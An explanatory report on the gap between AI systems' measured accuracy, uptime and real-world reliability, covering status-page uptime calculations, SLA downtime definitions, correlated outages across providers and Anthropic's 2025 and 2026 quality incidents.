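# The reliability gap between controlled testing and live use of AI systems, and what uptime figures leave out

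## What do uptime, accuracy and reliability each measure?

Companies that build or sell AI systems often sum up a system's dependability in one figure, such as "99.9% uptime" or "95% accurate". Uptime, which engineers also call availability, is the share of time, or of requests, in which a service responds. Accuracy is the share of cases in a test that the system gets right. Reliability, a stricter measure than either, is the probability that a system does its intended job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. People use the three words loosely and often assume that a system with a high figure for one also has high figures for the others.

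Accuracy scores usually come from controlled tests, in which the tester chooses or fixes the inputs, users and equipment. In live deployment, real people or organisations use the system on inputs the operator does not choose. A system can do well in a controlled test and much worse in live deployment, and neither an uptime figure nor an accuracy score shows how large that drop is.

### A service that always answers

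A service can be available and inaccurate at the same time. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) includes results from a test of AI search tools in which ChatGPT Search, OpenAI's web search tool, was the only one to answer all 200 queries. A measure that counted only whether a reply came back would have scored it at 100%, but it was completely right on 28% of the queries and completely wrong on 57%.

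That test is more than a year and a half old, and the products have changed since, but the same split still appears. In October 2026 a nonprofit put voters' questions to seven major chatbots, and 13.9% of the answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the public website and found similar results.

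Refusals complicate the picture. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, public broadcasters put 3,113 news questions to four assistants, which refused only 17. When journalists graded 2,709 of the answers, they found a significant accuracy problem in 20%. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) tracked ten chatbots on topics in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025 their rate of declining to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the rate at which they repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard built its test around known false claims, so 35% is no guide to ordinary questions. But the direction is telling. A chatbot can become more responsive by answering questions it used to decline, and get more of them wrong. (An uptime monitor would probably miss the change altogether,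 since a polite refusal is also a reply.)

Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true or accepted values. That definition comes from an international standard and is used in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk. NIST adds that anyone reporting accuracy should pair it with a test set representative of expected use. Even then, a score of 95% is an average over a fixed set of cases, and a user cannot work out from it alone how long the system will run before it makes an error.

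### Reliability as a function of time

Reliability puts the clock in. Adams, in *Availability*, a short NASA reference note, defines it as the probability that an item performs its intended function with no failure for a stated period, or a stated number of demands, under stated environmental conditions. If T is the time until the first failure, then

R(t) = P(T > t)

which is the chance that the system is still free of failure at time t. R(t) starts at 1 for a system that works when switched on, and it can only fall from there. "The system is 99% reliable" is therefore an unfinished sentence until somebody adds for how long.

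A system with high accuracy can still have low reliability over a series of requests. If it gets each request right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, its chance of completing 20 requests without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Independence is a strong assumption. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same overall rate. If all the errors fall on one kind of request, a user who never makes that request sees no failures, while a user who makes it constantly may see mostly failures.

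Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average stretch of working time from one failure to the next. When the failure rate is constant, it fixes the whole reliability curve, as Adams, in *Formulas*, sets out:

R(t) = e^(−t/MTBF)

When t equals the MTBF, R is about 0.37. On this model, a system with an MTBF of 1,000 hours therefore has only a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing, which surprises people who read the MTBF as a guarantee. A constant failure rate also means that the system's chance of failing in the next hour is the same however long it has been running. Adams considers this assumption suitable when failures come mainly from random outside stresses, but it suits an AI service less well. A faulty update, for example, raises the failure rate for everyone on the day the operator installs it, so the formula is only a first approximation.

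### Availability, and what the nines amount to

Reliability stops at the first failure. Availability carries on through the repair, and so it needs one more quantity, the mean time to repair (MTTR), which is the average time from a failure until the service works again. Over a long run,

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

or, more simply, uptime divided by uptime plus downtime. An operator can raise it by having fewer failures or by fixing them faster, and the final percentage does not reveal which. When a service needs several parts working at once, the availabilities multiply, provided the parts fail independently. A chatbot that depends on a model, a document store and a login system, each of them 99.9% available, is itself available about 99.7% of the time.

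Engineers describe high availability in "nines", so 99.9% is three nines. Each extra nine cuts the permitted downtime to a tenth. The last column of the table applies when an operator counts requests instead of minutes.

| Availability | Downtime in a 30-day month | Failed requests per million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 100 |

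All of this assumes agreement on what counts as downtime. Adams lists three measures of availability. Inherent availability counts only the time spent repairing breakdowns as downtime, achieved availability adds scheduled maintenance, and operational availability also adds logistical and administrative delays. The same system can therefore have three different availability figures, all correct, and a contract may define availability in yet another way.

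### Two services, both 99% available

A service that is 99% available is down for 7.2 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month. That downtime could be a single 7.2-hour outage (service A) or 432 one-minute outages (service B). The last two columns below give the chance, calculated with the constant-rate formula, that a job started while the service is up finishes without interruption.

| | MTBF | MTTR | Availability | One-hour job | Eight-hour job |
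|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 712.8 hours | 7.2 hours | 99% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Service B | 1.65 hours | 1 minute | 99% | 55% | 0.8% |

(An MTBF worked out from one outage is a very rough estimate. The contrast is large enough to survive that.)

Service A is a problem for people who need an answer the same day. If the outage runs from nine in the morning until after four, a call centre that relies on the service loses most of its working day. If it runs overnight, the call centre's staff may never notice, but the availability figure is identical. Service B would hardly affect them, because they can resend a failed question a minute later. It is a problem for anyone who depends on a long unbroken run, such as a caller in the middle of a spoken conversation, or a firm that leaves an agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps) to work alone for eight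 hours. Unless the agent can retry a failed step, or save its progress and resume, it will almost never finish on service B.

Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google met this problem in the company's office software. *Meaningful Availability* (2020) compares ten seconds of trouble at the top of every hour with six hours of trouble at peak time once a quarter, which add up to practically the same total. It calls the hourly fault a relatively minor nuisance, since users or their software can retry, and the six-hour one a major outage in which people lose nearly a full day's work. That ranking assumes people working at desks, and it can reverse for software that cannot retry. Simulations in *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), based on failure records from real services, also showed that the pattern of failures affects how well retrying and saving progress work.

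A count of real AI outages can leave out short ones like service B's. *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages (Wu, 2026), lists 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and 24 hours at 17 AI model companies from January 2025 to October 2026. They totalled about 2,587 hours, or roughly 3.6 hours each. Such a count would include service A's single outage but none of service B's 432, because each of those is far shorter than an hour. Wu checked incidents against the companies' own status pages and post-mortems, so the count also depends on how readily each company posts a notice. The total hours don't give an availability percentage, because a disruption on a status page may have affected only part of a service.

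### What a reliability claim has to state

A percentage alone does not give readers enough information to check a reliability claim. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that such a claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

AI differs most from older machinery in how failure is defined, and official bodies do not agree on the definition. NIST describes reliability as a goal for the overall correctness of a system's operation. Under a Bureau of Indian Standards document, a reliability assessment estimates failure-free operation and does not determine whether an output is factually correct. A chatbot that runs all month but gives false answers could therefore be reliable under the Indian definition and unreliable under NIST's. Pan and colleagues define failure broadly, including both wrong outcomes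 and unacceptable conduct on the way to a right one, such as an unauthorised action, a privacy breach or an unsound chain of reasoning. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a human. That seems right for a single case, but a system that handed every case to a human would have a perfect record and be useless, so an operator who adopts the rule also needs to specify how much of the work the system must complete.

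A silent failure is a wrong or degraded output delivered as if it were normal, with no error signal. NPR saw one when a tester asked Claude how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district and got registration deadlines later than the real ones. A voter who trusted that answer could find out only by missing the deadline. Pan and colleagues describe another, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component has visibly broken. Silent failures also make availability figures misleading. Nobody starts a repair until somebody notices the fault, so a system can give outdated answers for three weeks with no recorded downtime.

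The operating envelope is the stated set of users, inputs, tools and surroundings that the claim covers. Pan and colleagues would include the changes that the operator expects over time and any hostile use. The claim implies nothing about performance outside the envelope, which a system most often leaves through distribution shift, a difference between the mix of cases it was tested on and the mix it handles in use. For example, distribution shift occurs when a support chatbot was tested on last year's customer questions, but the company launches a new product and people begin asking about that instead.

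Evidence of reliability comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it holds only while conditions stay materially the same. It also requires a measure of exposure, which is the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as requests, task-hours or miles. Ten wrong answers in 200 conversations is a failure rate of 5%, while ten in 20,000 is 0.05%. If a newspaper article reports ten wrong answers without the number of conversations, no rate can be calculated. Pan and colleagues use collections of incident reports to study causes but do not compute rates from them because, they note, operators rarely record exposure for AI systems.

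A claim that combines these parts is much longer than "95% accurate", but a buyer could test it. For a shop's refund chatbot, the claim might define failure as any answer that misstates the refund policy, or any refund paid without authority. The envelope might be customers writing in English about orders less than 90 days old, with the current policy loaded. The claim would then state the chance of getting through 1,000 conversations without a failure, and the evidence would be 20,000 live conversations that staff have checked since the last change of model.

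### Targets and contracts

Operators seldom publish anything this complete. They usually have a service level objective (SLO), a target for a measured property of their service, such as completing 99% of requests in under 100 milliseconds. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract that promises a service level and sets the compensation if the operator misses it. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from Google's handbook on running large services, distinguishes the two by what happens when the operator misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an SLO. Google Search, for example, has no SLA with the public.

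The handbook's engineers advise stating how an SLO is measured and the conditions under which it is valid, which is close to asking for an envelope. They write that correctness matters for every system but is usually not the responsibility of the team that keeps the service running, because it often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure. That division of labour is sensible for a photo store or a mail server, but customers of an AI service are paying for the answer itself. An operator that keeps the same division can meet all its availability targets while nobody on its staff is responsible for how often the answers are wrong.

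## How is a published uptime figure calculated, and what does it leave out?

Most AI companies publish their availability on a status page, a public web page where staff log incidents and software calculates a percentage from the log, usually over the last 90 days. On 26 November 2026, OpenAI reported 99.26% for ChatGPT, 99.97% for its APIs (the connections through which other companies' software uses its models) and 99.94% for its coding agent, Codex. Over 90 days, that is about 16 hours of downtime for ChatGPT, 39 minutes for the APIs and 78 minutes for Codex. On 26 August, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.36% for its chatbot site, claude.ai, and 99.46% for its API, which come to 13.8 and 11.7 hours.

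The three largest cloud providers averaged about 99.97% uptime in 2024, according to Uptime Institute data quoted in Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem*. OpenAI's APIs match that average, but the two chatbots fall well short of it.

The figures changed a lot during 2026. The table's spring column gives OpenAI's figures for December 2025 to March 2026 and Anthropic's for the 90 days to 10 June. The September column comes from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

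| Service | Spring 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.91% (1.9 hours down) | 99.64% (7.8 hours) |
| OpenAI APIs | 99.99% (13 minutes) | 99.94% (1.3 hours) |
| claude.ai | 98.82% (25.5 hours) | 99.40% (13.0 hours) |
| Claude API | 99.17% (17.9 hours) | 99.50% (10.8 hours) |

The data-centre research firm Uptime Institute, in *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), put the Claude API's uptime at about 99.05% in late April and called that substandard for business use. Anthropic's figures then improved, but ChatGPT's downtime quadrupled by September and doubled again by late November.

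ChatGPT's decline probably looks worse in the uptime figures than it was for most users. The 99.26% covers 16 components, all of which have higher figures. The lowest is 99.55%, for the agent feature, while conversations were at 99.95%. Since the group figure is lower than every component's, it can't be their average. The components' separate downtimes add up to about 0.8% of the period, slightly more than the group's 0.74%. That would fit a rule that counts the whole group as down whenever any component is down, though OpenAI's page gives no formula. Under that rule, the agent feature would account for nearly 10 of the group's 16 hours of downtime, while conversations were down for about 65 minutes. The group also had only 12 components in spring, and under such a rule adding components could lower the group's uptime but not raise it.

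### How an incident becomes a percentage

OpenAI states under its figures that they are aggregates "across all tiers, models and error types", and that a customer's own availability may vary with the subscription, the model and the API features in use. If a tenth of users were on a plan that went down for 20 hours and nobody else was affected, an average over all users would show two hours of downtime, or 99.91%, which no user experienced. Some faults do affect a single plan or model. OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting ChatGPT Go conversations* (2026) records a short problem on one subscription plan, and Anthropic logged more than two hours of errors on its Opus 5 model on 18 August. A company whose software used only Opus 5 that afternoon would have been affected more than a customer using several models.

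The label that staff give an incident matters even more. OpenAI's status page runs on software from incident.io. According to the documentation, *Status Pages*, the software counts time in a "full outage" or a "partial outage" as downtime, and time under "degraded performance" or maintenance as uptime. In OpenAI's *Some users may experience issues loading or starting conversations* (2026), staff applied a fix 19 minutes after opening the incident and declared full recovery two hours after that. They labelled the incident degraded performance, so under that rule it added nothing to ChatGPT's downtime.

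The same rule may explain an oddity in the November figures. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI logged a 117-minute incident across 15 ChatGPT components on 3 September. Yet eight components, including search and voice mode, each show less than three minutes of downtime for the 90 days to 26 November, a period that includes that day. The most likely explanation is that staff classed most of the incident as degraded performance.

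Anthropic's *Uptime History* shows that its status page runs on different software, Atlassian's Statuspage. In a reply to *How do Stauspage calculate Availability* (Hulamani, 2021), an Atlassian employee wrote that only partial and major outages affect the uptime percentage. The two may not count equally. GitHub, the code-hosting company, counts a major outage in full on its status page but a partial outage at 30%, so an hour of partial outage becomes 18 minutes of downtime. GitHub describes its method as industry standard, but Anthropic may not use the same weights. If it does, the 13.8 hours of downtime for claude.ai could represent as much as 46 hours of partial outage.

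The same incident log can produce very different figures. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), a tally by a monitoring company, found that OpenAI had at least one open incident in 433 of July's 744 hours. Notebookcheck's figure for ChatGPT, from a period that includes all of July, comes to less than eight hours of downtime. Pingoru combines all OpenAI products and all severities, and an incident stays open until staff close it, so 433 hours greatly overstates the time a typical user lost. But it does show how much of the log the uptime percentage leaves out.

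### What a contract counts as downtime

Companies face a penalty for missing a service level agreement, but not for a poor figure on a status page, and they define downtime in detail in these agreements. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, last modified on 19 May 2026, promises 99.5% monthly uptime for the two API methods that generate responses from Gemini models. That allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

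Google considers a request valid if it follows the documentation and would normally succeed. It counts a valid request as an error only if the server returns a status code in the 500s, the range web servers use for their own faults. The service is in downtime when more than 5% of valid requests fail this way, but Google counts the downtime only if it lasts at least five consecutive minutes. It then subtracts the counted minutes from the total minutes in the month.

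Providers also throttle requests, meaning they turn them away when a customer sends too many or capacity runs short. A throttled request usually gets code 429, which is outside the 500s, and Google separately excludes errors caused by its quotas. A customer could therefore go hours without getting an answer and have no downtime to claim for. Google also excludes features not yet on general release, requests that use its search engine to ground an answer, causes outside its reasonable control, and faults in the customer's or a third party's software. It promises a minimum speed, but only to customers who reserve capacity and only on three models from the older Gemini 2.5 family.

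Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses a different formula for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), still current in August 2026, sets the threshold at 99.9% and has no minimum error rate or duration. AWS calculates the share of a customer's requests that did not fail in each five-minute interval, then averages those shares over the month. An interval with no requests counts as 100%.

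AWS, though, defines an error narrowly, as a request that returns "a 500 error code". Read literally, that leaves out code 503, which overloaded servers commonly return, although AWS may mean all codes from 500 to 599. The contract has no clause on throttling, but a request throttled with code 429 is not an error on either reading. AWS also excludes problems "caused by underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model", which is a very wide exception for a service whose purpose is to run models.

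The table applies both formulas to three hypothetical months of bad service. In each, every failure returns code 500 and no exclusion applies. Traffic is constant in the top two rows.

| What happens | Requests that fail | Uptime under Google's rule | Uptime under AWS's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady 4% error rate all month | 4% | 100% | 96% |
| Ten total outages of four minutes every day | 2.8% | 100% | 97.2% |
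| A customer runs a one-hour job each night, and the service is down for half of it | 50% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

With a steady 4% error rate, 40,000 of a customer's million requests fail, but the rate never crosses 5%. The four-minute outages add up to 20 hours in a 30-day month, but each one ends before the fifth minute. In either case, Google would owe nothing, while AWS would owe a credit of 25% of the month's bill. Both formulas also count idle hours as uptime, even though the customer would not have noticed an outage then. Half of the nightly job's requests fail, but the idle hours raise the uptime figure to 97.9%.

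A customer entitled to a credit has to ask for it. Google requires notice within 30 days, with log files that show each period of downtime. AWS requires the customer's own calculation of the monthly uptime percentage, with the date, time and availability of every affected interval. A customer without detailed logs will struggle to claim a credit, and neither contract covers whether the system's answers were right.

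### Counting minutes, requests or people

Google's formula is a time ratio, the share of minutes in which the service is up. A large online service is almost never completely up or down, so somebody has to choose an error rate above which a minute counts as down, or label the minutes by hand. Hauer and colleagues criticised the 5% threshold in the contract for Google's own office software because an error rate of 5.1% counted the same as one of 99%. A time ratio also doesn't reflect how many people are working when the service fails, as with the call centre's overnight outage.

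The main alternative is a success ratio, the share of requests that succeed. It needs no threshold, but it is affected by how many requests people and software send during an outage. Suppose a service works for three hours and then fails for three. If users send 1,000 requests an hour while it works and only 100 an hour to check whether it is back, the success ratio is 91%, though the service was down half the time. If their software instead retries automatically and sends 10,000 requests an hour during the outage, the ratio falls to 9%.

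Very active users also distort the success ratio. In one set of Google's data, 1% of users generated 62% of all events, and the ratio mostly followed that 1%. Hauer and colleagues also describe a Gmail customer with more than 100,000 users whose success ratio dropped sharply because an outside application could not handle large mailboxes and kept retrying without a pause. Only a handful of people had the problem, and even they could still read their email.

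Google's engineers had tried sending automatic test requests at regular intervals, but after years of work these still did not represent what real users do. So they developed user-uptime, a measure based on users' own requests. If a request succeeds, the time until the same person's next request counts as uptime, and if it fails, that time counts as downtime. A gap longer than a cutoff (30 minutes for Gmail) counts as neither, because the person has probably stopped working. The engineers then add up the minutes for all users and apply the usual formula, uptime divided by uptime plus downtime.

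Suppose a user makes four requests before taking a break. The first succeeds at 9:00, the second fails at 9:10, and the others succeed at 9:15 and 9:25. The user has 20 minutes of uptime and five of downtime, so their user-uptime is 80%. Their success ratio is 75%, because three of the four requests worked. If their software had retried ten more times between 9:10 and 9:15 and failed each time, the success ratio would have dropped to 21%, but user-uptime would have stayed at 80%. People who work longer still have more influence on the total, but that influence depends on their minutes of use rather than their number of requests.

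Windowed user-uptime separates one long outage from many short ones by searching for the worst stretch of every length, from one minute up to the whole month or quarter. For a window of length w, the score is

MCR(w) = the lowest availability in any stretch of length w

where MCR stands for "minimal cumulative ratio". Of the two 99% services compared earlier, the one with a single long outage has 0% availability in its worst hour. The one with 432 one-minute outages has about 98%, if they are evenly spaced. Google found the same contrast between two of its own products, Drive and Hangouts, which had identical availability over one month. A single four-hour episode was holding Hangouts back, whereas Drive had a steady run of short failures that would continue month after month until somebody fixed the cause.

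An AI company could calculate all this for its chatbot, since it knows which account sent each request and whether it returned an error. The measure is less informative for an API, because a customer's software may serve thousands of people through one account, and the AI company would see them as one very busy user. Outsiders can't calculate it without the logs.

### Operators' reports and users' reports

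People who don't trust a status page often turn to sites such as Downdetector, which collect complaints from users. *Cloud Uptime Archive* compared the two kinds of record for ordinary online services. Users had reported four of the five major failures that GitHub announced, but only two of the four that AWS announced. The two records overlapped little on minor failures. User-reported failures were more frequent and shorter. Most of them were rated moderate in severity, while most operator-reported failures were rated low. These ratings are hard to compare because the archive based severity on the number of complaints for user-reported failures, and partly on the operator's own rating for operator-reported ones.

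The number of complaints about an outage also depends on how many users are awake. When GitHub failed on 13 July 2020, its staff began investigating at 4:06 UTC, early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States. Complaints arrived only as people started work.

The largest recent count for AI comes from Ookla, an internet measurement company. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla analysed 3.72 million US Downdetector reports about four AI assistants and two cloud providers from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It called a day a "high-signal disruption day" if a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports for the whole period. The four assistants had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two.

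Part of that increase comes from the definition. Claude attracted almost no reports in early 2025, and its everyday volume rose from July as more people adopted it. The quiet months lower the median for the whole period, so a moderately bad day in 2026, with many more users to complain, can easily exceed ten times the median. ChatGPT had four of the five largest days for any AI assistant, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but its median is so high that few days qualify. Still, popularity probably doesn't explain all of Claude's 39 days, because Anthropic's own figures for spring were also much worse than OpenAI's.

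Users often misidentify what has failed. On 1 December 2026 OpenAI had a fault in the dashboards where API customers check their usage, but its models kept working. More than 80% of the Downdetector reports during the fault were about ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*. In October the same publication had described a rise in complaints about OpenAI on a day when the company's status page showed no new incident. An outsider could not tell whether the complaints were mistaken or the page was incomplete.

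Users can report an outage before the provider acknowledges it. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists a 24-minute outage on 20 August 2026 that OpenAI acknowledged 39 minutes after the complaints began, when it was already over. Complaints can show that something has gone wrong and roughly when, but they can't be used to calculate an availability percentage, because nobody knows how many people were using the service without trouble.

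### Why a second provider may fail with the first

A company that depends on one AI provider can sign up with another as a backup. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are down at once is the product of their separate chances of being down. On 4 September 2026 the published uptime figures were 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, which gives 0.0036 × 0.006, or about 0.002%. That is less than three minutes in 90 days.

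The day before, the two had been in trouble together for 78 minutes. Anthropic logged errors on several Claude models from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC, and OpenAI logged its incident across ChatGPT and Codex from 14:58 to 16:55. xAI's chatbot, Grok, failed during the same hours. Not every request failed, so 78 minutes is an upper limit on the joint downtime in that overlap. But even a tenth of it would exceed the independent estimate for the whole quarter. The correct formula is

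P(both down) = P(A down) × P(B down, given that A is down)

and status pages do not supply the last term. It could be many times larger than B's ordinary rate of failure if the two share a data centre, a network or a supplier, or if A's customers all switch to B at once.

The companies have explained only part of what happened on 3 September. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that SpaceX said an outage at its Memphis data centre had disrupted Grok, and apologised to its unnamed "impacted compute partners". Anthropic may well have been one of them, since it rents the entire capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, but Anthropic gave no cause in its incident notes. OpenAI told *Wired* that it had a "routing error" that began at about 14:43 UTC.

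Two other explanations circulated with less evidence. One was that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had failed in its East US region. Notebookcheck found no such incident in Microsoft's official history, and ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime that day. The other was that users switched from Claude and Grok to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This fits the order of events, since Claude's main incident began more than an hour before ChatGPT's, but nobody has published traffic figures that would test it. The overlap with OpenAI could have been a coincidence, but a customer planning a backup cannot assume that it was.

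Google's Gemini had no official outage on 3 September, so a customer with ChatGPT and Gemini would have kept one working service, while a customer with ChatGPT and Claude might have had neither. It would have been very hard to know beforehand which pair was safer, because providers disclose little about the infrastructure they share. Switching between products from the same company is even riskier. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) describes a Saturday in July when all three OpenAI services had elevated error rates at once.

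A clearer case of a shared cause came in November, when the tools that let ChatGPT and Claude read a user's Microsoft 365 mail and calendar failed at the same time. Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update* reports that both companies logged the problem on 12 November. Anthropic (2026) traced its failures to an incident at Microsoft and recorded errors for more than 24 hours. OpenAI labelled its incident "degraded performance", which its status-page software counts as uptime.

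## Can an AI service be up and still be failing?

Most availability monitors count the status codes in a web server's responses. A code in the 500s counts as a failure, while code 200, which means the server handled the request, counts as a success. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists codes for malformed requests, billing problems, rate limits, internal faults, timeouts and an overloaded system, but none for wrong answers.

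A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among likely next tokens. It goes through the same steps whether the answer turns out right or wrong, and the server has no correct answer to compare it with. A server that sends the text while the model is still writing it returns the HTTP 200 success code before most of the answer exists. Anthropic warns that in this case even an ordinary error can occur after the success code.

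Online services could be up and still failing before chatbots existed. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* classes an HTTP 200 (success) response with the wrong content as an implicit error, and says that only an end-to-end test can detect it. Such a test is easy to write for an online shop, because staff can request a product whose price they know and check the price. A chatbot is harder to test because it can give many acceptable answers to one question, and a good answer to that question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next.

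Software around the model can fail silently too. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) searched a commercial database of the kind agents use, looking for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The correct query returned 28,417 results. When they wrote the range with a hyphen instead of a comma, they got 160,884, the same number as with no size limit, so the database had evidently ignored the limit. When they wrote "vice_president" instead of "vp", they got no results. Every call returned code 200 (success) with no error message. An agent that made the hyphen mistake would receive a normal-looking list in which more than 80% of the entries were wrong.

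*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a similar fault in a gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to several AI providers. When two processes handled the same conversation at once, each read the history, added its own turn and saved the result, and whichever saved last erased the other's turn. The model then answered without part of the conversation. Response times, error rates and server health all looked normal. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because they happened to be testing how consistent a model stays over a long conversation. They rank silent failures as the most severe kind, but only two of the five failures in their catalogue are silent. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of how such failures happen than of how severe they are.

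### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Operators usually notice errors quickly. On 16 June 2026, several Claude models started returning errors at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records a public notice six minutes later. In 2025, faults began making Claude's answers worse on 5 August, but the earliest entry in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status-page record of the incident, is dated 9 September, five weeks later.

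Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes what happened in those five weeks. The company was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. On 5 August, a routing fault began sending some shorter requests to those servers, where they got worse answers. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing (how a service spreads requests over its servers), which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

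About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That is much more than 0.8% because each person sends many requests. If each request has a separate chance p of going astray, the chance that a user who sends n requests is affected at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a user who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of reaching it at least once. A coding agent can send a request for every step of a task, and with 300 requests the chance would be 91%. The real share of users affected was probably lower, partly because the routing was "sticky", which means that once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its follow-up messages were likely to go there too. As a result, fewer people got bad answers, but those who did got many of them.

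The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted also depended on where the customer bought the model. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud.

Two more faults began while the routing fault was still active. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's AI chips, and Claude occasionally chose tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. The error affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

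On 26 August, engineers released new code for choosing the next token. They also removed a temporary patch from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the older bug behind it. The patch had also been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut the chips used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on its small model, Haiku 3.5, and suspected that it affected two others. It began withdrawing the code one model at a time on 4 September and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

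### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, has engineers try the model by hand, and uses canary releases, which send a new version to a small group first. Anthropic says these missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test after a bad step. The evaluations were also noisy, meaning that their scores varied by chance.

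Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a healthy model gets 80% of them right. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of those answers is wrong, the score drops to 79.4%. With a fresh set of 1,000 questions each time, chance alone would typically move the score by about 1.3 points, so nobody could tell the fault from luck. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, the score would drop to about 67%, which would be obvious. Both estimates hold only if the test questions are routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch problems like the load-balancing error, which suggests that its earlier tests were not routed that way.

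Anthropic does not describe what it measured in its canary groups. Comparing error codes would have found nothing, and comparing the quality of answers in a canary release leaves even fewer answers to judge than in a full release. A small group may also never produce the batch sizes that triggered the token bug.

Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and later ones described different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's privacy rules, which most customers would want to keep, also made the faults harder to reproduce because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported.

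### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations after the 2025 incident, but about six months later it had another long decline in quality. This time the model was working normally. The causes were in Claude Code, which is built around the model, and in two related products. Customers who reached the same models through the API were not affected, so a test through the API would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes.

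| Change | In effect | Result of Anthropic's checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly less capable, much faster on most tasks |
| Old reasoning removed from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and trial use by staff |
| New instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

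Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At the high setting, it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests predicted the drawbacks of the medium setting reasonably well, but the company misjudged whether customers would accept them. It added notices that people could switch back, but most stayed on the medium default. After more complaints, it made high the default again.

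The change to idle sessions contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, engineers wanted to delete the old reasoning once, but the program kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored text, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

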